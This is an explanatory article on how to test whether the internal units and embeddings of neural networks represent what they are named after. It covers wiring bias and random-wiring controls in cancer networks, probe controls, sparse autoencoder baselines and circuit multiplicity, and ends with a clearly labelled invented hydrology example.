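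They recommend averaging the scores over many copies trained from different seeds. This makes the ranking less dependent on one seed, but it does not show which of two overlapping pathways matters. If half the copies send a gene's effect through pathway A and half through pathway B, the two pathways get equal average scores, even if only A is involved in the disease.

### Importance that comes from the wiring

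Some nodes score highly in every copy because of their position in the network. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias with artificial inputs, a control that Fortelny and Bock introduced in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020). They marked every gene as mutated and amplified in all metastatic tumours, and as normal in all primary ones. Every gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so no pathway was more informative than another.

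The nodes still had clearly different importance scores, and the differences recurred across retrained copies. This can happen because a pathway node adds up the contributions of its genes. If each gene contributes 0.01, a pathway with 10 genes receives 0.1 and one with 100 genes receives 1, even though every gene carries the same information. With the real data, the top nodes scored far higher than with the artificial inputs. Many lower-ranked nodes did not, which suggests that their importance came mainly from the network's connections.

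The second control kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random. The networks could no longer classify new patients' tumours (AUC close to 0.5), yet their importance scores were about as large as the real ones and again reproducible. These scores correlated with the real scores at 0.48, compared with 0.25 for scores from the artificial inputs. The correlation may be higher because this control keeps the real mutations. Genes altered in many tumours can influence the output under almost any labels, unlike genes that are rarely altered.

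Importance was strongly correlated with a node's reachability, the number of nodes from which information can reach it, and with its betweenness, which reflects how many shortest paths pass through it. Elmarakeby's team had anticipated a bias toward well-connected nodes and divided a node's score by its number of direct connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the mean. The correlations remained after this adjustment, which applies only to the most connected nodes and is based only on their immediate neighbours.

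### Subtracting the background

Esser-Skala and Fortelny proposed a correction that uses the shuffled labels as a background. They rescaled the real and shuffled scores to the same distribution, averaged them over the copies and calculated

corrected importance = real score − shuffled score.

AR and MDM4 kept positive scores, which supports the attention that Elmarakeby's team gave to MDM4. TP53, one of the top genes in the original ranking, had a negative score, which means that the network relied on it no more than one would expect from its position and pattern of mutations. This does not show that TP53 is irrelevant to prostate cancer. Because of the rescaling, the corrected scores average about zero, so some nodes would have positive scores even if the real labels were uninformative.

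The researchers then trained P-NET on a separate data set to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. The raw importance scores were surprisingly similar across cancers, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.83, but after the correction the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. A shared wiring bias would explain both results. The drop alone does not prove that the corrected scores are accurate, since adding noise would also lower the correlations, and different cancers do share some biology. Even so, agreement between cohorts is not enough to confirm a finding, since two networks can agree only because they have the same wiring.

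### Random wiring

If pathway knowledge makes these networks accurate, connecting genes to the wrong pathways should make them less accurate. Caranzano and colleagues tested this on 15 published models. They reassigned the connections at random but kept the number of genes in each pathway, so the random networks were as sparse as the originals. They trained each version 20 times, using a different split of the data into training and test sets each time. The table shows seven of the models. Where a model has a range, the researchers randomized different parts of its connections.

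| Model and task | Samples | Score | Database wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET, metastasis in prostate cancer | 1,011 | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PASNet, long or short survival | 464 | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet, Alzheimer's disease | 467 | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| BINN, disease type from blood proteins | 197 | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| DeepKEGG, recurrence in six cancers | 112–402 per cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
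| MPVNN, survival in ten cancers | 172–1,218 per cancer | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN, response to drugs | 198,929 | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

(The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival the model predicts correctly.)

None of the 15 models did significantly better with the database wiring, and three (DeepKEGG, MPVNN and PathDNN) did significantly better with random wiring. Those three differences are small, and the tests probably overstate their significance because the 20 divisions reuse the same samples. The average for MPVNN also combines large differences in opposite directions. Random wiring raised its score for colorectal cancer from 0.651 to 0.746 but lowered it for liver cancer from 0.710 to 0.598.

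Random wiring may work because almost every gene still connects to the output. PASNet has 28,171 connections for 4,359 genes. If these were assigned at random, each gene would have about an e^(−6.5), or 0.15%, chance of getting none, so only about seven genes would be left out. Random wiring may also work because metastatic tumours tend to have more genetic damage overall, which a node connected to almost any large set of genes could detect.

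### A conflicting result for P-NET

Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, had reached the opposite conclusion about P-NET, that the biological information was important for accuracy. They reproduced the model's published accuracy, then permuted its connections while keeping the same sparsity. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a model ranks patients, fell significantly.

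Their 30 runs used different starting weights but the same training patients and the same 102 test patients. The database wiring did better on those patients, but the comparison does not account for chance in which patients were in the test set. Caranzano and colleagues also varied the patients, which makes their result more relevant to new patients. Their random versions of P-NET scored slightly lower on average, so the real wiring may still provide a small benefit.

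A third comparison, *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), comes from a group that includes P-NET's original developers. They rebuilt the network and obtained a median AUC of 0.91 on the prostate data, the highest of the models they compared, but they describe P-NET, a randomly wired sparse network and traditional methods as similarly accurate. Pedersen's team also found that P-NET worked about as well with two hidden layers as with six, so most of the pathway hierarchy is unnecessary for the prediction.

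### What equal accuracy means for the names

When random wiring predicts equally well, accuracy is not evidence that the nodes represent the pathways they are named after. Likewise, the tests with random descriptors showed that accuracy was not evidence that river networks had learned the meaning of catchment attributes. In the randomly wired network, a node called "DNA repair" receives input from genes that mostly have nothing to do with DNA repair, so its name is wrong even though the network predicts just as well.

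Equal accuracy does not show that the names in the original network are wrong, because that network could rely on real differences between pathways while the random one reaches the same score in another way. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a graph attention network, which used a different database of gene interactions. The two models had similar precision-recall scores (0.89 and 0.86), but their predicted probabilities of metastasis differed by at least 10% for 50 of the 102 test patients.

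Caranzano and colleagues also compared which inputs mattered most in networks with database wiring and with random wiring. Of the 100 most important inputs in DeepKEGG, 21 were known to be related to tumours when the network used the database wiring, and 20 when the wiring was random. The importance rankings from the two wirings had a correlation of 0.56 in BINN and 0.40 in PASNet. They conclude that pathway information is not needed to find relevant genes. This is convincing for genes, which are correctly labelled in both networks, but the comparison does not test the pathway nodes. The correlations are also hard to judge without knowing how closely the rankings from two copies with the same wiring would correlate.

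### Stable pathway nodes and a known answer

Glettig and colleagues examined the pathway nodes, and their results are the best evidence that the nodes represent the pathways they are named after. Over repeated training runs, some pathway nodes in P-NET had consistently high importance, while importance in the randomly wired network was spread more evenly and varied more between runs. The researchers suggest that the consistently important nodes represent relevant biology.

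Wiring bias could produce the same pattern. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found stable scores even with shuffled labels, and random wiring can remove the highly connected nodes that cause the bias. Repeating the stability test with shuffled labels would help separate the two explanations. The advantage also did not extend to genes, as P-NET's list of the 20 most important genes changed more between runs than the lists from two simpler methods, random forests and support vector machines.

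In a second experiment, where the answer was partly known, Glettig and colleagues trained P-NET to predict whether TP53 was mutated, using other mutations and gene activity. The top three genes were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely linked to p53. The top pathway in the first layer was the p53-dependent response to DNA damage, and in the second it was gene regulation by TP53. Such a match would be very unlikely if the nodes were labeled at random.

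The match is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a pathway that contains the most informative genes tends to score highly even if its node only passes on their signals. The third-ranked pathway in the first layer was the trafficking of AMPA receptors, which transmit signals between nerve cells and have no obvious connection to p53. Without prior knowledge, a researcher would have no reason to trust the first pathway more than the third.

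### Rankings as hypotheses

Elmarakeby and colleagues present P-NET's rankings as a source of hypotheses to test in the laboratory, and most of the criticism does not undermine this use. A shortlist is useful if it contains more real targets than a random selection, even if wiring bias produced some of the entries. MDM4 remains a plausible target. *Targeting MDM4 as a Novel Therapeutic Approach in Prostate Cancer* (2022) also supports it, but describes the approach as independent of p53 status. Elmarakeby's team had proposed it for patients with normal TP53. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* (2026) still cites MDM4 as a potential target revealed by P-NET.

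The networks may also tolerate some errors in the databases. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) report in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that training can weaken false connections. This would make the remaining connections more credible, although a node that loses most of its connections no longer summarizes the pathway it is named after.

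Researchers have proposed ways to check the rankings before testing them in the laboratory. Goo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical testing for uncertainty of P-NET by DeepLIFT*, developed a test for the uncertainty in P-NET's importance scores. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (2026) examines how much random starting weights change the ranks of individual molecules, separately from the effect of the layer sizes the analyst chooses.

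Such checks are needed because familiar findings can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) notes that researchers often cite the recovery of known relationships as evidence that a model is biologically plausible, although even untrained networks can produce importance maps that look meaningful. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers and reports that 54 compared their models with networks that lacked biological wiring, but only 22 compared them with other biologically informed networks. It also reports little work on how the choice of database affects the results, even though the database determines the nodes' names.

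## Tests of what an embedding means

The controls for the cancer networks compared a real score with the score of a network from which meaningful information had been removed, for example by shuffling the labels or randomizing the wiring. Researchers can test an embedding in a similar way. The table lists nine tests and what researchers can conclude from each.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Cost when data are few |
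|---|---|---|---|
| Score a probe on held-out sites | A probe that memorized its sites | Whether shared weather explains the score | Takes sites away from the fit; impossible with one site |
| Fit the same probe to random targets | A probe flexible enough to fit anything | Whether the network uses the information | Minutes of computing |
| Repeat the probe on untrained networks and raw inputs | Crediting training with information that was already there | What the extra information represents | Minutes of computing |
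| Retrain and align the embeddings | Labels that depend on the random seed | Errors that all the copies share | Several trainings on the same small record |
| Simulate a system with known truth | A method that fails even under favourable conditions | Whether the real system resembles the simulation | Many trainings, but no new data |
| Profile likelihood | Confidence in a value that the data do not determine | Errors in the model's equations | Hundreds or thousands of refits |
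| Change the embedding and check the output | A quantity that the forecast ignores | Whether the quantity has the right name | Minutes, but the direction to change is uncertain |
| Change the physical input and check the embedding | A label with the wrong physical response | Responses to other changes | Minutes, if the correct response is known |
| Compare with an independent measurement | Wrong timing, size or level | Places and years without measurements | New fieldwork, or data kept out of the fit |

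### Held-out sites and random targets

A site can be new to the probe, to the network or to both. If the network trained on a site but the probe did not, a good score there shows that the same mapping from the network's memory to soil moisture works across sites. If the site is new to both, a good score also shows that the network computes the same internal quantity at a river it was not trained on. With few sites, analysts can leave out one at a time, refit the probe and combine the scores. Leaving out whole regions is safer, because neighbouring sites have similar weather.

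A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language network that gives each word in a sentence a vector. Their probes had to identify the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. In the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which tag. They defined

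selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed the real score. Dropout, the usual remedy, did not reliably raise it. Fitting the probe to fewer sentences improved selectivity for parts of speech but significantly reduced accuracy on a harder grammatical task.

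Selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that assigning each word one random tag creates a fairly trivial task that does not resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe had the lowest selectivity, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the answers, which penalizes complicated probes without a separate control.

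For daily records, the control has to account for the calendar. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe's target depends partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this second control.

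A hydrologist could replace position with day of the year. A random yearly curve would then serve as the random label, and it would be as smooth as the real snow record so that it is equally easy to fit. To shuffle the data, the hydrologist would pair each year's memory with another year's snow. A probe that does equally well on the shuffled years has learned only the seasonal cycle. Lees and colleagues' controls, which use another catchment's memory and a half-year shift, follow the same logic.

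### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Even a selective probe may find information that was present before training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which represent an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning.

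The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model described the texts that activated the feature, then tried to identify from that description which words activated it in other examples.

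The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. Scores fell close to chance only in a separate control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Random weights can therefore produce features that are easy to describe, as long as the input is consistent.

The features themselves differed. In random networks, most responded to one or a few specific words, such as "tasks", while in the later layers of trained networks they responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can miss this difference, not that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

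In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). In a simulation with 3,200 known features, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction was therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder had found the true features.

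*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomized networks. If the trained network beats all B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to go below 0.05. This test suits small data sets because it requires no new observations.

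The raw inputs provide another baseline. An LSTM's memory is a fixed function of the weather it receives, so it cannot contain more information about snow than the weather does. Training can only make that information easier to extract. If a simple running sum of snowfall and melt matches the snow record as well as the memory does, the memory's match is no evidence that the network learned anything more complex than that sum.

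*Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* compares the surface store of its model, LandWM, with a regression on past rain. The store correlated with measured soil moisture at 0.82 without any fitting to the stations, while the regression, which was fitted at each station, reached 0.79. To distinguish the two, the researchers examined 36 storms that a rain gauge recorded but the satellite rain estimate missed. LandWM also receives satellite observations of the ground, and its store came closer to the measured change than the regression did in 26 to 28 of the 36 cases. The store therefore reflected more than past rain, although its median rise was only 0.009, compared with 0.052 in the soil.

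### Retraining and alignment

To compare two trained copies, analysts run both on the same inputs, fit a map from one embedding to the other on some years, and score the map on different years. The map should allow only changes that are compatible with the claim being tested. Analysts may reorder cells and flip signs when testing "cell 4 is snow", but may use any linear map when testing "the memory contains snow". In a stricter test, they fit a snow probe to one copy, map the other copy's memory into the first copy's coordinates, and apply the probe without refitting it.

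Some agreement between the two copies is inevitable because both receive the same weather data. Comparing untrained networks on that data can show how much. Copies trained on the same ten winters may also agree because they learned the peculiarities of those winters, so training some copies on different years is worthwhile.

Agreement between copies of a model is not enough to establish what an embedding means. When the researchers replaced LandWM's physical equations for the satellite signals with neural networks, two copies still agreed on the surface store, with a median correlation of 0.87, but the store's correlation with measured soil moisture was only 0.32. In the original version, the correlation between copies was 0.99. Copies can also agree because ordinary training does not explore the alternatives, as happened with the transpiration fraction in the global hybrid model.

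### Simulated records of realistic length

A simulation provides the true values for snow or soil water that real records lack. The analyst generates flow from a known model, adds realistic errors, trains the network and applies the same probe. The simulated record should be as long as the real one, because success with 120 simulated years, the amount Khandelwal and colleagues used for training, would be weak evidence that the method works on a river with 15 years of data. Simulating a river without the quantity of interest also helps, because it shows how often the method falsely detects that quantity.

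The LandWM study simulated three years of soil moisture on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, using different equations from those in its model. Five of the model versions compared predicted the satellite signals about equally well, and in each of them a fitted probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.84 with true soil moisture. When the surface store was read directly, without a probe, its correlation with true soil moisture was 0.83 if the model used physical equations to predict the satellite signals and 0.18 if it used neural networks instead.

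Those results might have depended on the simulation using the same satellite equations as the model, so the researchers repeated the test with different equations, and separately with sideways water flow and unrecorded irrigation. The direct correlations for LandWM were 0.81 and 0.78, respectively. This makes the result more convincing, although a simulation can't include errors nobody has thought of.

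### Profile likelihood

Retraining shows which solutions the training procedure happens to find. Profile likelihood, the fix-and-refit method from the first section, searches more systematically. If ψ is the fixed parameter, θ stands for all the others and ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, the profile is

ℓ_p(ψ) = max over θ of ℓ(ψ, θ).

The values of ψ for which ℓ_p is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% interval. The threshold is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A sharp peak means that the data determine the parameter, and a broad plateau means that they are too few or too noisy to do so. The profile of the scale c in the single-store example is instead completely flat.

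Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, applied the method to equations that contain small neural networks. They profiled the physical parameters rather than the network's weights, because different weights can produce exactly the same function. In simulated chemical and biological systems, replacing a known term with a network sometimes had little effect on how well the data determined the other parameters. In the respiration model, however, the network could cancel any error in Q10, so the data alone could not determine Q10.

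*Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) notes that the way the refitted parameters change can also reveal which combinations of them the data determine. For the store, tripling c would cut the readout weight to a third, which shows that the data determine only their product.

The method takes a lot of computation with neural networks. Loman and Baker started each fit from 100 to 400 points, so a profile with 20 values could take 2,000 fits or more. Too few starts can give false confidence, because a failed fit looks like evidence against that value of ψ. Ignoring autocorrelation in the errors has the same effect. If 3,650 days contain only as much information as 180 independent points, treating the days as independent makes the drop in log-likelihood about 20 times too large and the interval about 4.5 times too narrow.

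An ordinary LSTM has no parameter for snow, but an analyst can fit a small snow model to the same flow record and profile the amount of snow to see which values fit the record. If a wide range of values fits, the record cannot justify reading the LSTM's memory as millimetres of snow either.

### Error bars from blocks of time

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing observations at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result. Drawing single days would treat successive days as independent. If each of two series had a day-to-day correlation of 0.95, the error bars on the correlation between them would be about 4.4 times too narrow.

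Block resampling keeps stretches of the record together. For seasonal snow, the natural block is a year from October to September, because the snow usually starts from zero each autumn. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 15 years at random from a 15-year record, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the correlation, or refit the probe and score it on the years that were not drawn.
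3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the probe also needs an internal test, both copies of a repeated year must be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe is tested on data it was trained on.

A block should be longer than the system's memory. A groundwater store that carries water over for several years needs blocks of several years. A 15-year record contains only a few of those, so the error bars are rough and usually too narrow. When the claim covers many rivers, the analyst should resample rivers or whole regions, because extra years at the same sites do not show how sites differ.

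### Changing the memory

A probe can find information that the network ignores, so the next step is to change the embedding and see whether the output changes. In language model research, the standard method is called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes running the network on an original input and an altered one, then repeating one of the runs with a single internal value copied from the other.

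For a river, the two inputs could be a snowy winter and a mild one. Copying the whole memory from one to the other would tell the analyst little, because it would also transfer soil water and everything else. The analyst should change only the part associated with snow. If w contains the weights of a linear snow probe, c the memory cells and Σ their covariance matrix, then

c′ = c + δΣw/(wᵀΣw)

changes the probe's estimate by exactly δ. It moves the cells in the direction in which they usually vary with that estimate. Changing them along w alone could produce combinations that never occur in normal operation. Random changes of the same size provide a baseline for the effect on flow.

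Both positive and negative results can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews cases in which removing a component had no effect because other parts of the network compensated. In other cases, a change activated a route to the output that the network did not normally use. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions that rule out such cases. When data are scarce, the direction Σw is also uncertain, so the analyst should repeat the experiment with probes fitted to resampled years.

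### Changing the weather

Changing the physical input tests whether the embedding responds as the real quantity would. The LandWM researchers added storms of 20 to 50 mm to the rain data and compared the resulting rise in soil moisture with the rise measured after natural storms of the same size. The table gives the median rise as a fraction of soil volume.

| Model | Storm on one grid cell | Same storm over the whole region |
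|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| LandWM, with each cell's water flows calculated separately | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Recurrent network in place of the water balance | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Soil measurements after natural storms | 0.108 | 0.108 |

With only the single-cell test, LandWM would have looked nearly correct and the recurrent network would have looked useless. The regional test, which LandWM failed, reversed that ranking. LandWM's estimate of how much rain soaks in depends partly on rain in neighbouring cells. Real storms usually cover many cells, so the regional test is closer to natural conditions. The forest-cover test on river networks had a weakness similar to that of the single-cell test, because the training data contained no examples of the change it made.

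### Agreement with a measurement

A comparison with measurements is much stronger if the analyst fixes the conversion from embedding to physical quantity beforehand. In the version of LandWM whose store reached only 0.32, a probe fitted to the soil stations reached 0.81. The information was somewhere in the network, as the probe showed, but the direct comparison showed that the store did not represent the quantity it was named for.

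When measurements are scarce, most of them are better used for testing. An analyst with twelve snow surveys could use two to set the scale and zero point of a chosen cell and the other ten to check it. Fitting a 64-weight probe to all twelve would leave none for testing. The measurements also have to be independent of the network's inputs, which rules out snow estimates modelled from the same weather data.

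### Whether an explanation is unique

Many different explanations of the same network can pass strict intervention tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that calculated XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates, an average of 535.8 per circuit. The researchers then started from two possible algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They swapped internal values between inputs and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both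 algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this size experiment had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that many of these differences may not matter. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a word-copying task. The circuits differed in structure but worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a difference in small networks they had trained to use two separate rules, so the negative result for the Pythia models is credible.

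Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control it. This argument is weaker when the explanations are about physical quantities. Two different circuits can both compute XOR, but if two readings of a river model give 200 and 300 mm of snow for the same place and day, at least one is wrong.

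### What a causal reading requires

"Snow in the network causes high flow" can be a claim about the network or about the river. We can test the claim about the network by changing the network's memory. Testing the claim about the river requires evidence about what would happen if less snow fed it, and a network that predicts recorded flow perfectly can still get that wrong.

Records alone cannot establish what an embedding means, because different causes can produce the same pattern. If sunshine and snowmelt always rise together in spring, a network could attribute the extra flow to either. An experiment would vary one without the other. When that is impossible, a natural experiment may help. LandWM treats storms as natural experiments because rain falls largely independently of the soil beneath it. Double machine learning instead adjusts for common causes, but it assumes that the data include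 all the important ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common ways that claims go further than the evidence. Researchers find a circuit that works and call it the only one, or they see a low prediction error and assume that they have recovered the true factor. Stating the assumptions behind such a claim lets other scientists check whether they are true. For example, researchers who interpret an embedding as snow might assume that the rain gauges catch a constant share of snowfall and that no unrecorded reservoir delays the flow.

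### An invented snow cell

In this invented example, a hydrologist has 15 years of daily weather and flow data from one mountain river. She trains an LSTM with 16 memory cells, and it predicts flow well in years kept out of training. Cell 7 has a correlation of 0.88 with snow from a conventional model, so she calls it the snow cell. The peaks in modelled snow average 300 mm, with a standard deviation of 90 mm. She then applies the tests, starting with the one that takes the least work.

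| Test | Result | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average yearly cycle | Correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.62 | Cell 7 may follow more than the calendar |
| Resample whole years | 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.81 | The same, but the strength is very uncertain |
| Pair the cells with other years' snow 999 times, choosing the best cell each time | 30 shuffles reach 0.62 (p = 0.031) | The match is probably not luck |
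| Repeat on 20 untrained networks | Best cell reaches at most 0.55 (p = 0.048) | Training probably made snow easier to find |
| Calculate a running sum of snowfall and melt | Correlation of 0.74 | Cell 7 adds nothing to a simple snow formula |
| Change the memory on 1 April to match 100 mm less snow | Spring flow falls by 4 mm if only cell 7 changes, and by 45 mm if all cells do | The forecast uses snow information, mostly outside cell 7 |
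| Remove 50 mm of January snowfall from the weather data | Snow estimate falls by 30 mm, and some of the flow is lost before the melt | The response has the right direction but the wrong size and timing |
| Retrain ten times | Best single cell varies from 0.35 to 0.66; a probe on all cells, from 0.55 to 0.63 | The information belongs to the whole memory |
| Profile the snowfall in a small snow model | Peaks from 240 to 420 mm all fit the flow | The memory has no reliable scale in millimetres |
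| Simulate 20 records of 15 years with known snow | Typical error of 70 mm in the yearly peak | The memory can separate only very snowy winters from poor ones |
| Compare with six winters of measured snow | Correlation of 0.75 between yearly peaks | Real snow is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it |

Resampling single days would have given an interval of 0.60 to 0.64 in the second test, and she might have stopped there. In the simulations, the error is 70 mm and the natural variation is 90 mm, so the estimates account for about 40% of the variance in the peaks (1 − 70²/90²). The six measured winters are too few to be conclusive, since about one in twelve random orderings would give a correlation at least as strong, in either direction.

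She has only one river, so she cannot hold out a site, and her conclusion applies to that river alone. She can say that networks trained on its record probably carry some information about how snowy a winter was, and that the network she tested uses this information in its forecast. She cannot say that cell 7 represents snow, read the memory in millimetres, or rely on it to predict how the river would respond to a smaller snowpack.
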